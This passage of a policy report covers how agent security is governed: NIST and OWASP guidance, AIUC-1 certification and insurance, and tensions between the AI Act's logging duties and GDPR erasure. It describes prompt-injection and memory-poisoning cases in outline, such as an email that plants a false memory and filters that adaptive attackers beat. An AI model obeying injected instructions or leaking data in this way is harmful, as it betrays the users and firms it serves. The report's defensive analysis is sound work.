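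According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and write related guidance on autonomous agents. It may also revise its advice on managing logs.

OWASP, the security project, has published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. It lists risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, and helps teams plan what to defend against. The six agencies include it among their recommended resources. It is not a certification scheme, so a vendor that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may mean anything from having a tested control for each risk to having only written about each one.

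### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

Companies that want something to show customers can follow a standard, and the two best-known general ones cover how an organisation manages AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and handling risks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews, and auditors can certify organisations against it. Both apply to every kind of AI, and a company can follow them well and still run an agent that obeys instructions an attacker has put in an email.

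AIUC-1 is narrower and more technical. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for agents with help from the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, according to Schellman, an audit firm accredited to assess companies against the standard.

| | What it examines | What a certificate would establish |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | How an organisation handles AI risk | NIST issues none |
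| ISO 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | An auditor found that the system met the standard |
| AIUC-1 | An organisation's controls and its agent's behaviour in tests | An auditor reviewed the evidence and the agent went through technical tests |

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a certified maker of customer-service agents, describes the process. A company collects evidence and fixes any gaps, then its agent undergoes tests that cover false statements, unsafe tool calls and adversarial attacks. The company receives a certificate, a full audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website and sales material. The voice-agent company ElevenLabs is also certified. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the tests included prompt injection, and ElevenLabs said certification had enabled "leading insurers"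 to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time.

A buyer learns much more from the audit report than from the badge, since the same badge could be awarded after a weak test or a strong one. The useful details would be the attack success rate, whether the attackers adapted to the defence, how many attempts they had and how much legitimate work the agent completed. A customer service agent may also have few tools, so its result would be little evidence of how a coding agent with terminal access would perform.

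The Cloud Security Alliance, which lists certified companies in its public registry, says testers attack the agents every quarter. Quarterly testing suits agents better than a yearly audit because a new model can change how an agent responds to attacks. But if a company replaces its model at a random point in the quarter, customers will use the untested version for about six weeks on average.

Insurance is meant to reward companies financially for good defences. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand", and the article describes how insurers can require certain steps before certification. In the earlier example, a $30,000 defence prevented $40,000 in expected losses, but half of those losses fell on clients, so the company had no financial reason to buy it. If the company were legally liable for its clients' losses and insured for the full $40,000,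 the insurer could offer customers with the defence a discount of more than $30,000 and still save money. Without a reliable test, however, the insurer could not tell which customers had a working defence. It would have to charge everyone the same, and insured companies would have even less reason to spend money on prevention.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it offers certification, auditing and insurance for the same agents. A strict standard might drive away paying customers. Losses on insured agents would give AIUC a reason to be strict, but only to the extent that it bears them itself. Published test results would let outsiders judge which incentive is stronger.

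### Keeping logs while deleting memory

Deleting an agent's memory for security or privacy reasons can conflict with duties to keep records. Suppose the firm that uses the office assistant to sort job applications finds that one applicant's email planted a false memory 30 days ago. The firm wants to delete the entry, but once the AI Act's record-keeping duty applies, it must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

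The Act does not require anyone to keep the agent's memory. It requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it lists minimum contents for those logs only for remote biometric identification. The firm could record that the assistant saved an entry from a particular email at a particular time and used it twice, and that an administrator then deleted it. If the assistant cannot read that log, it cannot pick up the false memory again from there.

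Separate logs only partly resolve the privacy question. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs them, and gives people a right to have data erased in many circumstances. The AI Act leaves that law in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR, in turn, does not require erasure where another law requires the company to keep the data. The two laws are therefore compatible in principle, but the company still has to decide how much of each log it needs.

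One practical arrangement would be to keep three kinds of record apart:

| Record | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | The agent | After a reset, a correction or a valid request |
| Log of events, sources and tool calls | Authorised staff, not the agent | After the required period, at least six months for high-risk systems |
| Full text of emails and conversations | A few investigators | As soon as they no longer need it |

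Without the full text in the log, an investigator may see that the assistant followed an email but not which sentence misled it. The six agencies lean towards keeping more, and recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions. They also warn that agents' stores of sensitive data attract attackers, a warning that applies equally to a complete log.

Some memory defences make separation harder. SSGM, for example, corrects an agent's working memory from a permanent log. If the firm deleted an applicant's details from the working memory but not from the log, the next correction could restore them, so the firm would have to delete them from both. If the agent is outside the high-risk category, the AI Act's logging duty does not justify keeping personal data, and the firm would need another justification, such as investigating attacks.

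### Vague rules and rules that go out of date

Rules that are vague or late give companies little reason to pay for defences now. Providers of high-risk systems can wait until December 2027, and even then they will have to decide what "appropriate" robustness means. The EU's explanation for the delay, that missing standards made compliance harder, supports this criticism. But there is less evidence that the delay has changed what companies do. Binance and several US banks tightened their controls after attacks, without any new rule.

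Voluntary documents can also have legal effects. Another NIST draft applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that regulators and people suing a company might use the document to judge whether the company took reasonable care. A company that ignored well-known advice could then struggle to defend its choice in court, but the risk would affect its decisions only if it expected to be sued.

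Detailed rules could instead require defences that soon fail. If a law had required injection filters in early 2025, a company could have complied by using one of the filters that adaptive attackers later beat more than 90% of the time. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. A law that required a person to approve every command would have kept the weaker check in place, or made companies pay for both with almost no gain in detection. NIST and its partners expect operators to keep changing how they carry out the October practices as new technical solutions appear.

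This worry applies much more to defences that depend on a model's behaviour than to limits on access. Limits on an agent's network connections, passwords and write permissions are decades old, and they still restrict the agent after an attacker has fooled the model. Regulators could require such limits in some detail with little risk that they would soon become useless. For filters and trained models, regulators would do better to require a result in regularly updated tests and let the company choose the method.

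At present, the clearest duties often concern records. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and providers' technical documents for ten years, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. An inspector can quickly check whether a log exists, but needs skilled people and time to check whether an agent resists adaptive attackers. Companies therefore have an incentive to improve what is easier to inspect. Excluding monitoring, Adversa AI's survey found almost no link between vendors' certificates and their agents' defences. Logs help companies investigate attacks and detect drift, but they cannot recover salary data that the assistant has already sent to a stranger. Regulators could change companies' incentives by asking providers, as part of the duty to state a system's tested robustness, to report attack success rates under adaptive attack together with the share of legitimate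 tasks completed.
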